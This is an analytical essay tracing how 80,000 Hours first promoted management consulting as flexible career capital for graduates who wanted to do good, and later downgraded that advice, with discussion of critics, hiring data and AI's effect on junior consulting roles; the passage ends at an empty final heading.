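# Management consulting as career capital in 80,000 Hours' advice

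## What 80,000 Hours first said about consulting

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to help solve large global problems, with risks from artificial intelligence now at the top of its list. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded the organisation in July 2011, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its name is the length of a working life, which its *Why read this guide?* calculates as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In the mid-2010s, 80,000 Hours promoted management consulting as a good first job for graduates who hoped to do good later, but it has since moved away from that advice.

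The advice depended on the idea of career capital, 80,000 Hours' term for whatever puts a person in a better position to have an impact later. The 2023 version of its *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* lists skills, connections, credentials, character and runway. Runway is savings, measured by how long someone could live comfortably with no income. Transferable career capital, which 80,000 Hours usually called "flexible", is useful in many kinds of job, while narrow career capital helps in only a few paths. *In which career can you help the most people?* (2017), part of the book edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, gives marketing and management as examples of flexible skills, since almost every organisation needs them, and expertise in Kenyan microfinance as an example of a narrow one.

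Management consultants advise organisations on how to perform better. Strategy consultants work on top-level decisions, such as which markets to enter or how to set prices. The leading strategy firms, McKinsey, Bain and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), are known as the Big 3. Other consultants help to carry out a strategy, for example by making recruitment more efficient. The Big 4 accounting firms (PwC, Ernst & Young, Deloitte and KPMG) mostly do this second kind of consulting, while small boutique firms specialise. New graduates usually join as analysts, and people with MBAs join as associates. According to *Management consulting*, 80,000 Hours' full report on the career, both typically spend one or two months on a project before moving to another client, often in another industry. Junior consultants spend much of their time on slides, email and building databases, and the rest on client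 meetings and business problems, with tight deadlines.

### Keeping options open

80,000 Hours' early case for consulting is most persuasive, and I think reasonable, for a graduate with good grades who wants to do good but doesn't know which problem to work on. Two years at a Big 3 firm would give them regular feedback and mentoring, able colleagues who would later move into senior posts in different places, and a name on their CV that employers in most fields recognise. They would earn enough to save or donate. Short projects would give them inside experience of several industries, including some government and nonprofit work. The general skills would still be useful if they later chose to work on global health or AI.

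80,000 Hours' first message was about making money to donate, a strategy it called earning to give. *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, argued that a person could help others far more by taking a lucrative job and donating much of the pay than by following a conventional ethical career. Another 2011 post, *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy*, likewise ranked bankers and entrepreneurs above aid workers. One argument for donating was that a donor can move money to whichever cause looks best, whereas a charity worker has far less choice about where to work. This argument carried over to consulting.

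80,000 Hours' *How important is keeping your options open?*, written some time before October 2014, applied that reasoning to skills. It began with unpublished research by Aspen Impact Careers into why so many graduates of elite universities enter finance and consulting. The biggest reason seemed to be a desire to keep their options open, which was also how the employers marketed themselves. 80,000 Hours thought the graduates had a point, and that altruists had more reason than most people to keep their options open, because they must find out which cause matters most as well as what they are good at, and their answer about causes may change.

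The post's author tried to quantify this by polling several people who had worked on prioritisation research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then 80,000 Hours' parent organisation. They predicted that the top recommendation of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would be more effective in two years' time, by anywhere from 50% to 300%. If careers improved at the same rate, someone unable to switch causes after two years would lose 30–70% of their annual impact.

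80,000 Hours' *Why and how to keep your options open*, from about October 2014, uses the poll to support a small model. A person who does one unit of good in every five-year period does 8 units over 40 years. Someone who moves to an option twice as good after the first period does 1 + (7 × 2) = 15 units. Someone who moves to an option twice as good as the last every five years does 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 128 = 255 units.

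The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are generous. 80,000 Hours conceded that the people it had polled were probably biased, and that it was less clear whether careers would improve as donations did. The model also assumes that a flexible person can enter each better option when it appears. Whether two years at McKinsey gives anyone that ability is an empirical question, and 80,000 Hours offered only the rule of thumb that it is easier to move from a high-status corporate career like consulting into the social sector than the other way round.

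In February 2014, 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the most difference?* had already ranked sixteen careers for altruistic graduates in their twenties who could plausibly get into them. Consulting came second, behind tech entrepreneurship. It scored 5 out of 5 for career capital, 4 for donations, 2.5 for advocacy and 2 for direct contribution. Consulting ranked so high because career capital counted three times as much as each of the other criteria. On the other three scores alone, it would have come eleventh, below medicine, journalism and the policy side of the civil service. 80,000 Hours described the scores as informed judgement calls and expected them to change significantly.

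The article on career capital followed in October 2014, according to 80,000 Hours' archive. The EA Forum's *Career capital* entry cites it, under Todd's name, for the advice that people uncertain about their careers should build flexible career capital. 80,000 Hours explained the reasoning at length in the 2017 edition. Jobs disappear and new ones appear, people's interests change more than they expect, and the problem that looks most pressing in one decade may not in the next. Flexibility is most valuable at the start of a career, when uncertainty is greatest. 80,000 Hours advised people to commit to one path and do well in it rather than dabble, provided that the skills and contacts would be useful in many others.

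### The 2015 review

The philosopher Nick Beckstead did the research for a fuller career review, *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, which 80,000 Hours published on 31 March 2015 and updated in April. In May it announced the review in *New in-depth profile on management consulting* and described the recommendation as "similar to before".

The review presented consulting as a fallback for two kinds of reader. Some had strong academic credentials and no firm long-term plan, wanted to see a variety of businesses, and had no high-impact alternative immediately available. Others wanted to earn to give but were not a good fit for quantitative trading or technology entrepreneurship. 80,000 Hours rated the path only "sometimes recommended", which meant that readers should choose it if it suited them better than the other careers 80,000 Hours recommended. It also marked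 the review as exploratory. A shorter version of *New in-depth profile on management consulting*, on a page that lists 80,000 Hours' posts, leaves out the condition about having no high-impact alternative.

Getting in was hard. Beckstead's full report puts acceptance at top firms at 1–3%, a figure that goes back to an industry guide's statement that such firms received 10,000 résumés for entry-level openings and hired 100 to 250 people. One consultant thought that even a very well-qualified applicant should not be more than 50% confident of an offer. Those who succeeded could expect 60-hour weeks as standard, a good deal of travel, and the pay that 80,000 Hours reported in US dollars:

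| Level | Typical annual pay |
|---|---|
| First-year analyst | $55,000–80,000, plus a bonus of $5,000–10,000 |
| Second-year analyst | $60,000–120,000, plus a bonus of $10,000–20,000 |
| Consultant with an MBA | $80,000–170,000 |
| Senior consultant (MBA and 2–5 years) | $280,000 |
| Junior partner | $450,000 |
| Senior partner | $600,000, plus a bonus of up to $3 million |

Investment bankers at comparable levels generally earned more, so the case for consulting never rested on pay alone.

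A substantial fraction of consultants leave after two or three years, partly because many top firms push out the weakest performers. The flexibility argument depends on where they go. A consultant at a top firm told 80,000 Hours that perhaps 25–50% of analysts went on to an MBA at the firm's expense, provided they returned for at least 18 months, and that another 10–20% were promoted to associate without an MBA. Consultants also commonly left for policy and the civil service, a chief-of-staff post with a senior official or the head of a large company, a strategy team elsewhere, a job with a former client, a start-up, or venture capital or private equity. Some former consultants worked at the Gates Foundation or the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

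About half of the candidates for promotion pass each of the three steps from associate to partner, so roughly one in eight associates who try for partnership succeeds. The announcement gives a figure of about 10%. *The Firm*, Duff McDonald's history of McKinsey, suggests a similar rate for the 1990s, when one in five associates became principals and half of those became directors.

80,000 Hours reported that, of the people it had coached who went into consulting, about a quarter disliked it and felt stressed, another quarter liked it, and the other half were positive overall but had found it difficult. The report does not give the number of people behind these fractions. 80,000 Hours also said that all the junior consultants it had spoken to felt they had learned a lot.

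80,000 Hours disclosed that it had relied on only three main sources: an interview with one analyst at a top strategy firm, a 2011 careers guide from the publisher WetFeet, and McDonald's book. These are adequate for a first look at an industry, but they are weak support for the central claim that consulting gives graduates more later career options than their alternatives would. The list of what consultants go on to do is largely one insider's impression, and Beckstead's first question for further investigation was whether statistics on this exist.

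Better statistics on exits would still have lacked a comparison group. The people who get these jobs tend to come from elite universities, with good grades and a record of initiative. 80,000 Hours had itself publicised a study by Rivera on this in February 2015. The study, based on interviews with over 100 recruiters, found that elite firms screened heavily on university name and extracurricular achievement. People with these credentials would probably have done well anyway. Nobody followed similar graduates who took other jobs, which would have been necessary to learn what consulting adds.

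The report's most striking number has the same problem. The report gives McKinsey alumni a roughly 1 in 690 chance of running a public company worth at least $2 billion, the best odds of any employer surveyed. The figure comes from a 2008 newspaper article and is McKinsey's workforce of 11,000 divided by its 16 alumni who were then chief executives. It doesn't measure a new recruit's chance of becoming a chief executive, or how much working at McKinsey improves that chance.

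### How the message outgrew the review

Many readers would have come across consulting outside the review. The 2014 ranking had already placed it second, with a perfect score for career capital. A career quiz followed on 31 July 2015, according to Product Hunt's *80,000 Hours Career Quiz* (2015). It asked six questions and returned a list of recommended careers. 80,000 Hours explained in the guide that readers who selected "early career" got options ranked mainly by their potential for career capital. A job whose main attraction was career capital was likely to rank well on that setting, regardless of the advice about fallbacks on a separate page.

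80,000 Hours rewrote its career guide in 2016 and turned it into a book. The text as of April 2017 is hedged in places. It says consulting "can work" for someone really unsure what to do long-term, but that anyone with a clearer idea probably has something better available. It also warns against equating career capital with prestigious jobs like consulting. Its stories, however, favour corporate experience. The chapter on career capital opens with Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight from university, soon hit a ceiling and went back to the corporate sector for several years. It then describes how Rob Mather, founder of the Against Malaria Foundation, learned management and persuasion in sales and consulting. The closing summary omits the hedges, and its first piece of advice is to work somewhere with a reputation for high performance, "e.g. top consultancy or technology firms". 80,000 Hours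 later acknowledged, in *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*, that the guide had featured such jobs prominently.

The guide was also meant for the larger audience. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) said its most effective work was probably spreading key ideas, including flexible career capital. About 15,000 people a month read the guide's first article, and about 1,500 of them finished the guide.

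Some readers acted on the idea. 80,000 Hours counted "plan changes", cases where it had significantly altered someone's career plans, and scored each one 0.1, 1 or 10 for its likely impact. In a random sample of 30 changes with the lowest score, ten people were heading for the "corporate sector for skills", the largest category. That category made up three of a sample of 30 changes with the middle score, and none of the 32 top-scoring changes from 2015 and 2016. It covers more than consulting, and the low scores partly reflect weak evidence that these people meant to work on a top problem afterwards.

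## Why 80,000 Hours downgraded consulting

80,000 Hours moved away from consulting gradually, and for several years it published advice favouring consulting alongside advice favouring alternatives. In spring 2015, it suggested consulting to graduates with strong credentials who were unsure of their long-term plans. That November, Benjamin Todd defended one of the main alternatives in 80,000 Hours' *Working at effective altruist organisations*. Todd thought many readers worried too much that a job at an EA organisation, though worthwhile, would hurt their later career prospects.

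Todd accepted much of the case against these jobs. Few employers had heard of GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism. The jobs led to no obvious next post, most colleagues were young and had little time to train anyone, and joining was partly a bet that the movement would keep growing. But the number of people involved had been roughly doubling each year, and when an organisation doubles in size without hiring people above its existing staff, their responsibilities roughly double. Todd also listed recent achievements, including $500 million in pledges to charity and a place at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. He knew people who had been at McKinsey or Harvard Business School and had found their EA contacts more valuable.

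Todd warned readers that he was biased, since he worked at an EA organisation and wanted people to join it. His argument from growth was good in 2015, but it favours joining a young movement early and weakens if growth slows.

### A mistake that took years to correct

In 2017, 80,000 Hours drew up an explicit list of priority paths, the careers it ranked highest for its top problems, and put most of its core staff's time into helping readers enter them. It also changed how it valued its results, judging in its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) that a plan change that scored 10 was probably worth more than ten times one that scored 1, and perhaps a hundred times. Moves into the corporate sector to build skills, which had scored low the year before, now looked much less important.

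The same review listed 80,000 Hours' advice on career capital among the year's mistakes. Some engaged readers were focusing on consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship, which 80,000 Hours now thought were rarely the best early options for anyone focused on its top problems. It thought most of these readers should try to enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate school. Narrow career capital was usually more useful to them than transferable capital, and they could build it in jobs that did good immediately. Entering early also mattered because some priority paths needed committed people much more at that time than they would a few years later.

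80,000 Hours headed this entry "People misunderstand our views on career capital", but conceded in the text that it had put too much emphasis on flexibility, that it had listed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of its career ranking, and that both still came up highly in its quiz. The heading understates 80,000 Hours' own responsibility, since readers who took the ranking at face value had understood it correctly.

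The promised clarification, due in January 2018, did not appear that year. In the 2018 entry of *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of errors, the staff admitted that the old article was still misrepresenting their views and that critics on the EA Forum had been right to complain. They had added a warning note to the article, a year later than they should have. This happened because Todd had little time to write, and the equivalent of two full-time staff, one of them mostly occupied with the podcast, looked after hundreds of pages of old content. The quiz was given a disclaimer and had been removed by 2020.

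Another 2018 entry weakened the point about waiting. 80,000 Hours said it should have been more sceptical of its survey figures on how much organisations prefer getting a recruit now to getting one later, but it kept its core advice. By 2019 it said it was unsure how to weigh urgency against career capital.

### The 2019 argument

Todd set out the full case in the 2019 article that urged readers to look at other options before committing to consulting. 80,000 Hours aimed it at people who shared its longtermist view, which gives great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. Many of the people 80,000 Hours advised stopped looking for alternatives once they had a consulting offer. Some already had doctorates from top programmes in relevant fields and still thought they needed some time in consulting.

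Todd started from the idea that career capital should open up jobs with more impact later. The jobs that 80,000 Hours ranked highest usually require specialised knowledge of areas such as AI policy or biotechnology. This premise is reasonable for research and much policy work, but weaker for the practical jobs that every organisation has to fill, and Todd made a partial exception for those.

He then argued that consulting rarely provides this knowledge because consultants learn about whatever industries their clients are in. People he knew had learned about sewage companies, IT systems at Japanese banks, and the law of mergers and acquisitions.

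The argument also depended on graduates with consulting offers having better options. Todd guessed that someone able to get an offer from a top firm had at least a 65% chance of finding a better option through a wider job search. He suggested research jobs at think tanks, posts with members of Congress, graduate study in economics or machine learning, AI companies, promising start-ups, and nonprofits such as GiveWell or the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thought the average job in most of these categories would usually be no better than a Big 3 offer, but that people good enough for the Big 3 probably had a chance at the best ones.

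The 65% figure is a guess unsupported by data. Todd also guessed that consulting was the best option for perhaps 10% of the people who might get such jobs. The two numbers are consistent only if 65% is a cautious minimum, or if many people would fail to find a better option that they have.

Consulting firms make offers around September, while graduate schools and other employers usually decide between December and February. A student may therefore have to turn down McKinsey before knowing whether anything better will come along, and on Todd's figure it might not up to 35% of the time. He advised students to try out alternatives before their final year, for example through a policy internship. Competition was also a problem. 80,000 Hours had noticed in 2018 that people in the EA community were focusing too much on jobs at EA organisations, given the number of positions.

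The remaining premise is that consulting's main attraction, its transferable skills, gives people better fallback options. Todd replied that an economics graduate student also has plenty of fallbacks, and that someone in policy can change which problem they work on. Consulting is best at keeping corporate jobs open, which is less useful to people who don't plan to earn to give. It also lets people sample several industries, but a graduate who doesn't intend to stay in consulting isn't trying out a job they might keep, and 60-hour weeks leave little time to look into others. Todd's reply works well for economics and machine learning, but less well for a small nonprofit that few outside employers have heard of, as he had acknowledged in 2015.

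### Consulting compared with a good nonprofit job

Todd tested the argument by comparing strategy consulting with a job at a good nonprofit in a top problem area. He thought consulting was the best of the prestigious corporate jobs for career capital, while people often saw nonprofits as the worst first step into a priority path. If the nonprofit job built about as much career capital as consulting, then a job at an AI company or graduate school should build at least as much.

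Todd didn't think consulting was clearly better for making connections. He granted that consulting firms hire impressive people and have alumni in many industries. But a junior consultant mostly meets other consultants and people in the clients' industries, while someone at the nonprofit meets experts on the problem, possible future collaborators, and mentors who can help a newcomer avoid setting the field back. Contacts outside the field still have some value because they may join it later.

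The nonprofit did better on knowledge, for the reasons already given, although someone from another industry may know things their new colleagues don't. He thought consulting was good for building skills but overrated, since consultants get better formal training but rarely manage anyone in their first few years.

Todd argues that a stint at McKinsey signals intelligence, competence and conscientiousness, but that anyone who can get the job can probably show these already, for instance through their academic record. He adds that employers in the priority areas are often more impressed by relevant work. For AI policy, a year at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI might be a better signal than a year in a corporate job, which some academics hold slightly against a candidate. Todd probably understates what the firm's name adds, because top firms are so selective that an offer gives employers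 evidence of ability that good grades don't.

Consulting was clearly better only for saving money, and even then people often said they had saved less than they hoped because their colleagues spent freely. Todd added that a corporate job might raise the risk of giving up on social impact altogether. The risk at the nonprofit was that someone who achieved little there would have no famous employer on their CV.

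The comparison depends heavily on the word "good", because Todd still believed that corporate jobs often build more career capital than typical nonprofit jobs. A new graduate with little experience therefore has to tell a good nonprofit from a typical one before joining it.

### New views and old messages

Some of this was new thinking, but 80,000 Hours had believed the rest for years and explained it badly. Todd attributed the poor communication to a memorable idea, that a consultant could do more good than a nonprofit worker. The idea spread in simplified form, and 80,000 Hours found it hard to correct. It began trying to clarify its position in 2015, but its advisers still met engaged readers who overvalued corporate jobs.

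80,000 Hours had changed its views about where people were most useful. Its priority paths had shifted towards policy and research in niche areas, for which a corporate job is not the best preparation. It had also become less keen on earning to give, so keeping well-paid options open mattered less. And it had become more confident about which problems were most pressing.

80,000 Hours' confidence about the top problems is what most weakens the original case for consulting, which rested on flexibility. Someone who has settled on AI risk gains much less from being able to switch. A graduate who doesn't share that confidence doesn't have that reason to give up flexibility, so the older advice still has some force for them.

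### Did the consultants get ahead?

Todd also noted that over seven years 80,000 Hours had seen a number of people take prestigious corporate jobs and then return to work with direct impact. Most didn't seem to have gained obviously more useful skills, or to have reached better positions sooner, than people who had focused on impact throughout, some of whom had raised millions of dollars for charity or founded new fields. Todd did not conclude that the corporate jobs had been mistakes. The people who took them weren't obviously worse off either, and seven years earlier there had been fewer alternatives.

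One of Todd's examples was Lewis Bollard, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy who had spent a year at Bain. Bollard called the job "a sort of a cop out". He took it because he wasn't ready to work full-time on animal advocacy and was looking for work during an economic slump. He thought he had mainly learned about particular business sectors, but that consulting could still make sense for people who wanted to give money or manage a nonprofit. Bollard is an awkward example because the same article names factory farming as a cause for which consulting is likely to be a better choice than usual.

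Todd's other example was himself. He would probably have gone into investing otherwise, and he thought 80,000 Hours had given him better career capital: colleagues he expected to work with again, more interesting achievements, and knowledge of how to run a social impact organisation. But he co-founded an organisation that succeeded, so his experience is a poor guide to what a junior employee would gain at one.

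Todd's wider evidence was informal, with no count of the people involved and no common measure of how they had done. The people he compared had chosen their own paths and may have differed in commitment or ability from the start. Looking at consultants who came back leaves out those who stayed in business or lost interest in doing good, and it is just as easy to overlook people who tried an EA job and left. Those who joined EA organisations early also benefited from the movement's growth. A better test would compare graduates who accepted consulting offers with graduates who had similar records but declined theirs.

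Todd was also judging the field he worked in, and in 2019 his organisation learned that it had been too optimistic in similar judgements. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked some of the people who had made the plan changes 80,000 Hours valued most what they would have done without it. 80,000 Hours reported that some gave it a significantly smaller role than it had claimed, and that Cotra estimated it had overstated its impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. When it claimed to have sped up someone's career change, it had also failed to account properly for the career capital the person would have gained in the meantime.

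The track record is still some evidence against the old advice, because 80,000 Hours had promoted these jobs and had strong reason to notice if they were advancing people's careers. The track record can't show that going straight into a nonprofit is better, and Todd didn't say that it could.

### Who should still consider consulting

In the 2019 article, Todd still called consulting a good early option, especially for practical "do-er" types, though he was less keen on it for researchers. He thought it could be the top choice for someone who was heading for operations or government and had found no good direct route. It also suited people who wanted to keep earning to give open as an option, or who needed a high income for personal reasons. The case was much stronger for someone who might excel and reach partner unusually quickly, though the same talent might also help them succeed in other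 careers.

The case for consulting also depended on cause and place. People in global health often recommend it as an early step, and Todd thought this was because unusual specialised knowledge and connections count for less in that field. A former consultant interested in factory farming might enter the meat-alternatives industry. Money is also scarcer in both causes, which makes a high salary more useful. Todd thought consulting compared a little better in Europe than in the US, because Europe had fewer good start-up jobs and its government posts had less influence over new technologies.

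He encouraged students to apply if they had a reasonable chance, because job applications are unpredictable, and said a consulting internship could be worth doing even for someone who preferred another career. He suggested that people who had already spent two or three years in consulting consider moving to policy or to operations at a higher-impact organisation, though those in roughly the top 10% of their cohort, or without enough savings, might stay longer.

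### The 2026 guide

Consulting has a smaller place in 80,000 Hours' present advice, the 2026 career guide. In *Which jobs best advance your career?*, Todd says he has worked with many people who learned a lot at firms like McKinsey and later moved to something more meaningful. He therefore rejects the wholly negative view that talented graduates who join such firms are lost for good. But he recommends six other kinds of step, starting with jobs at small, growing, high-performing organisations. The others are policy jobs, carefully chosen graduate study, learning a marketable skill in 3–12 months, anything at which the reader might excel, and immediate work on a problem. The closing exercise lists large organisations, including consultancies, last.

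Todd's case for small organisations includes an estimate of junior staff's chances of promotion. He assumes that an established organisation has one manager for every five juniors, and that managers stay nine years and juniors three. Over three years, a third of a management post opens for every five juniors, so each has about a 1 in 15 chance of promotion. If the organisation doubles in size over the same period, growth adds one post, and a 25% chance that the manager moves up adds another quarter. Including the original third of a post, that makes 1.58 openings for five juniors, or about a 32% chance each.

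The calculation is correct, but it doesn't apply to the Big 3, where regular departures make room for promotion. Also, not every small organisation doubles in three years. Todd warns that many small organisations are dysfunctional, that they usually offer less formal training, and that some people he has advised learned faster in larger ones. He is more persuasive about the kind of experience people get. Someone who wants to found a start-up will learn more by working at one than by advising large corporations.

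The guide also follows up a case from 2019. Todd had met a magician, Romil Depala, who was choosing between consulting and a chance at a national television show in India, and Todd thought magic was the more exciting path. Depala never sold the show, but he released a documentary and helped create online channels with billions of views. He now helps nonprofits working on AI risk reach larger audiences. This one case doesn't show how such unusual choices usually turn out.

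### Is AI closing the entry route?

Todd gives one reason for caution that was absent in 2019. He writes that standardised junior office jobs seem among the easiest to replace with AI, which makes starting at a large, well-known firm less attractive than before, or at least riskier. So far the evidence supports this better for consulting as a whole than for the Big 3.

The broadest figures come from Revelio Labs' *The Industry That Advised Disruption is Being Disrupted* (2026), which analyzed job postings and staff profiles at leading consulting firms. Demand for consultants was about 40% below its 2023 peak, compared with a fall of about 20% across all roles. Hiring of entry-level consultants had fallen by 10% after peaking in 2023, while demand for senior consultants had risen by 55% since 2020. In 2015 the firms had nearly four entry-level consultants for every AI role, but by 2025 AI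 roles outnumbered entry-level consultants. Automation could explain the timing, but so could the end of a hiring boom in 2023. Changes in the work are stronger evidence of automation, as postings for junior consultants mentioned process improvement and project tracking less often, while those for AI roles mentioned process improvement and automation more often. Tarki and Raczynski (2026), in *AI Is Upending How Consulting Firms Hire Talent*, also describe professional services firms cutting junior hiring sharply as AI takes over routine tasks.

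Accounting firms with consulting arms show the change most clearly. Stan (2026), in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*, reported that PwC in the US was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists. PwC's British firm cut graduate hiring in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Top consultancies freeze starting salaries as AI threatens pyramid model* (2025). Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*, reported that the British firm's entry-level intake in 2026 was about 1,300, roughly the same as in 2025. The firm's chief executive blamed economic instability and low investment, and expected hiring to recover.

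The Big 3 are still recruiting. Bain planned to hire 25% more graduates in Britain in 2026 than in 2025, and BCG planned to hire at least as many as before, according to City AM's *BCG, Bain and Alvarez to ramp up entry level hiring*. BCG's chief executive said in the firm's *AI changing consulting and pricing models* that BCG had grown during 2025. People Matters, citing Reuters, reported that McKinsey would hire more entry-level staff and expand its North American workforce by 12% in 2026. First-year pay for new US graduates at the Big 3 was $135,000–140,000, including bonuses, in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Irish Times.

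These firms want to keep attracting applicants, and Bain and McKinsey don't publish exact hiring figures, but business schools give some independent support for their claims about hiring. Lem (2026) found in *The MBB Aren't Hiring Fewer MBAs* that Big 3 recruitment at London Business School was level with previous years. At Cambridge's business school, the share of graduates entering consulting had dropped from a third to about 20% in a few years, but the number joining the Big 3 had risen in 2026. This doesn't guarantee much to a student applying now, because the firms recruit 12 to 18 months ahead, and McKinsey's co-head of recruiting told Lem that they don't know how the world will look by then.

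Careers staff at both schools told Lem that the firms increasingly want MBA students with a specialism, often in technology or healthcare, even for generalist posts. If the firms start choosing new graduates the same way, the undecided generalists to whom 80,000 Hours first recommended consulting will find it harder to get in.

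## The case for broad experience, and where the two sides differ

The best-known defence of broad experience is Richard Ngo's *The career and the community* (March 2019), though it wasn't mainly a defence of consulting. Ngo, who worked on AI safety, argued that most committed EAs should spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, usually outside EA organisations. He thought the movement's social life pushed graduates towards those organisations instead. The people who gave out money and advice worked there, so jobs there carried status even when nobody explicitly recommended them.

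Ngo granted that an EA job teaches the skills the movement most needs, surrounds people with others who share their values, and does some good immediately. But he thought important skills transfer well, so someone who has led one team can lead most others. He also thought EA contacts become less useful once a person can reach nearly everyone else through people they already know. And an employer has to pay and supervise a new graduate. Ngo guessed that such a hire takes six months to two years to become a net benefit, though he called the guess very uninformed.

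He expected people to find better mentors elsewhere, such as a professor who supervises well or an experienced start-up founder. They would meet older and more senior people, and could take more risks because success in that job wasn't their main goal. EA organisations could later assess them more easily and put them to work sooner. Some would do so well that they should stay where they were. A senior executive at the World Bank can influence whole governments. No student can count on becoming one, but a couple of years on that path would show whether they had a realistic chance.

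Ngo thought that those who came back might be more than ten times as valuable as they had been as new graduates, though he was very uncertain. This figure compares people with their younger selves, so it leaves out what they would have learned by spending those years in an EA job.

Ngo's argument from past mistakes is stronger. By 2019 the movement was recommending politics, which it had not done a few years earlier, and some people who might have gone into politics had presumably turned to other careers by then. Ngo thought that if EAs had deferred more to ordinary career advice five years earlier, the movement would have had more people with general career capital and more people in fields that had since become priorities. He accepted that this would also have had drawbacks, and had no strong opinion on whether they outweighed the benefits.

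### Hutchinson's reply

Michelle Hutchinson, who worked for 80,000 Hours, replied that people who can get a job at McKinsey can often get a more targeted job that is nearly as good a credential. Someone curious about policy would do better at a top think tank, where they would build relevant knowledge and contacts and find out whether policy suited them. She suggested asking which option would leave a person further ahead in a priority path in five to ten years. She wrote that broad experience is sometimes the better choice by that test, but that in 80,000 Hours' experience, narrow career capital is better more often.

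The test is better than Ngo's comparison because it counts the same years on both sides, but her answer to it rested on advisers' impressions.

Ngo and Hutchinson both used the example of Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Ngo thought the networks and credentials of Matheny and his team mattered as much as their skills. Hutchinson agreed, but pointed out that Matheny had gained his in national security, intelligence and technology policy. She argued that a career in consulting or corporate law would have brought him impressive contacts, but not the ones he needed to found CSET. The example fits both views, because Matheny had gained experience outside EA organisations, as Ngo recommended, and in fields relevant to the problem, as Hutchinson recommended.

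Ngo clarified that he saw consulting and an EA job straight after university as two extremes, and was not presenting either as ideal. He had mentioned consulting only as an example, and offered to replace one of the two mentions with think tanks, which he agreed were a great first step. But few jobs are that good in so many ways, and new graduates rarely get them, so most graduates face a harder choice between general and narrow experience than Hutchinson's example suggests.

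This left them disagreeing mainly about people without an excellent targeted offer. Ngo wanted the community to encourage a wider range of jobs by default. Hutchinson worried that readers would stop applying to EA organisations, some of which occasionally hired people within two years of graduation. She advised applying for those jobs and for others that build career capital at the same time, since an application takes little effort.

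### The consultants' own case

Consultants made a more direct case in August 2021, when the EA and Consulting Network (since renamed Consultants for Impact) published three posts based on interviews and other input from more than 15 consultants. In the first, Agarwalla, Lichy and Grabaak described consulting as promising for many people, depending on their skills and the problems they cared about. Consultants learn to run projects with many stakeholders, break down messy problems, and explain things to anyone from shop-floor staff to chief executives. One BCG consultant received four weeks of training before their first project. A McKinsey consultant said that some firms spend five-figure sums on an employee's continuing training.

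The network openly acknowledged consulting's drawbacks. Firms expect new consultants to work across industries before specialising, which can delay work on a chosen problem by a few years. The hours are also long. Habiba Islam, who had worked at PwC before joining 80,000 Hours, said that one of the biggest drawbacks of a busy corporate job was having no time or "headspace" to think about values and causes. This weakens the original case for consulting, which was aimed at undecided graduates. As a partial remedy, the network suggested that consultants ask for a later start date or a few weeks' leave.

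Junior consultants also have little say over their projects. Agarwalla, Grabaak and Glade estimated that 1–3% of projects at strategy firms were both socially valuable and a good match for EA priorities. Another 5–20% had some other social value, and 5–30% offered unusually good learning without much direct impact. They called these numbers extremely rough. Managers, who typically had four to six years' experience, reported spending at least half of the previous 6–12 months on work they considered impactful. At the 15–20% annual turnover given in the network's third post, on the EA Forum, most of the people hired with them would have left by then.

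In the comments on *Beginning your management consulting career*, a reader asked how long it takes to acquire most of the transferable skills. The reply was that some take one or two years, and that getting regular work on a chosen topic usually takes more than two. This fits Todd's 2019 argument about specialist knowledge.

The same reader asked how many people stay longer than they should. The network had not asked its interviewees this, though one former consultant wished they had left sooner. The reply described the problem as "lifestyle drift" rather than a change in values, and attributed it to salary, the next promotion, and a lack of time to look into other careers. It said the sample was probably biased because most interviewees were still consultants. The network had also chosen people it regarded as having high-impact careers, so the interviews could not show how often consulting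 leads to one.

In *Should young EAs really focus on career capital*, Adekoya, Tan and Michael B. thought the EA movement had underestimated the risk of people's values drifting while they built career capital outside it. They suggested that people in outside jobs stay connected through EA friendships, events or side projects.

### Advice that changes every few years

The forum user lexande raised a different objection in April 2019, in the comments on *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*. lexande asked how anyone could reliably choose narrow skills for the needs of the next five to ten years if 80,000 Hours' views had changed so much in the previous five to ten. A field might still be important by then but have plenty of qualified applicants. Someone could spend years preparing for operations work at an EA organisation, fail to get a job, and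 be left with similar work at an ordinary business or an ineffective charity.

lexande thought the consulting advice showed who pays for such changes. People had made plans and sacrifices lasting several years because 80,000 Hours strongly recommended consulting or technology start-ups, and now found that it placed little value on what they had done. lexande, in *Towards better EA career advice*, also urged EAs to be more cautious about recommending 80,000 Hours to newcomers as a source of general career advice.

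The original poster, a contractor about to join 80,000 Hours full-time, replied that most of the advice was robust even if the best option changed. For example, someone who had prepared for AI policy work in government could move to a think tank or to another area of technology policy. The poster added that if a field became crowded because people had followed the advice, that was good for the world. lexande objected that 80,000 Hours also had a responsibility not to leave people who trusted it worse off. Its staff answered that they took that responsibility seriously. They expected their views to keep changing, though more gradually, and asked readers to make career changes more cautiously than they would if the advice were perfect.

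Seven years later, the reply looks right about AI policy. 80,000 Hours still recommends it, and Todd said in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours that organisations still badly needed people in policy, communications and operations. lexande's worry is more justified for other fields. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would do little or no further research on careers unrelated to AI, so readers who had specialised elsewhere lost some of its support, even though it still valued their work.

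The consulting example supports lexande's complaint about responsibility better than it supports the argument against narrow skills. 80,000 Hours presented consulting as the flexible choice, and flexible skills should keep most of their value when the advice changes. If the people who took that advice gained little, then 80,000 Hours overestimated either how flexible consulting was or how useful flexibility was.

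### Did the correction go too far?

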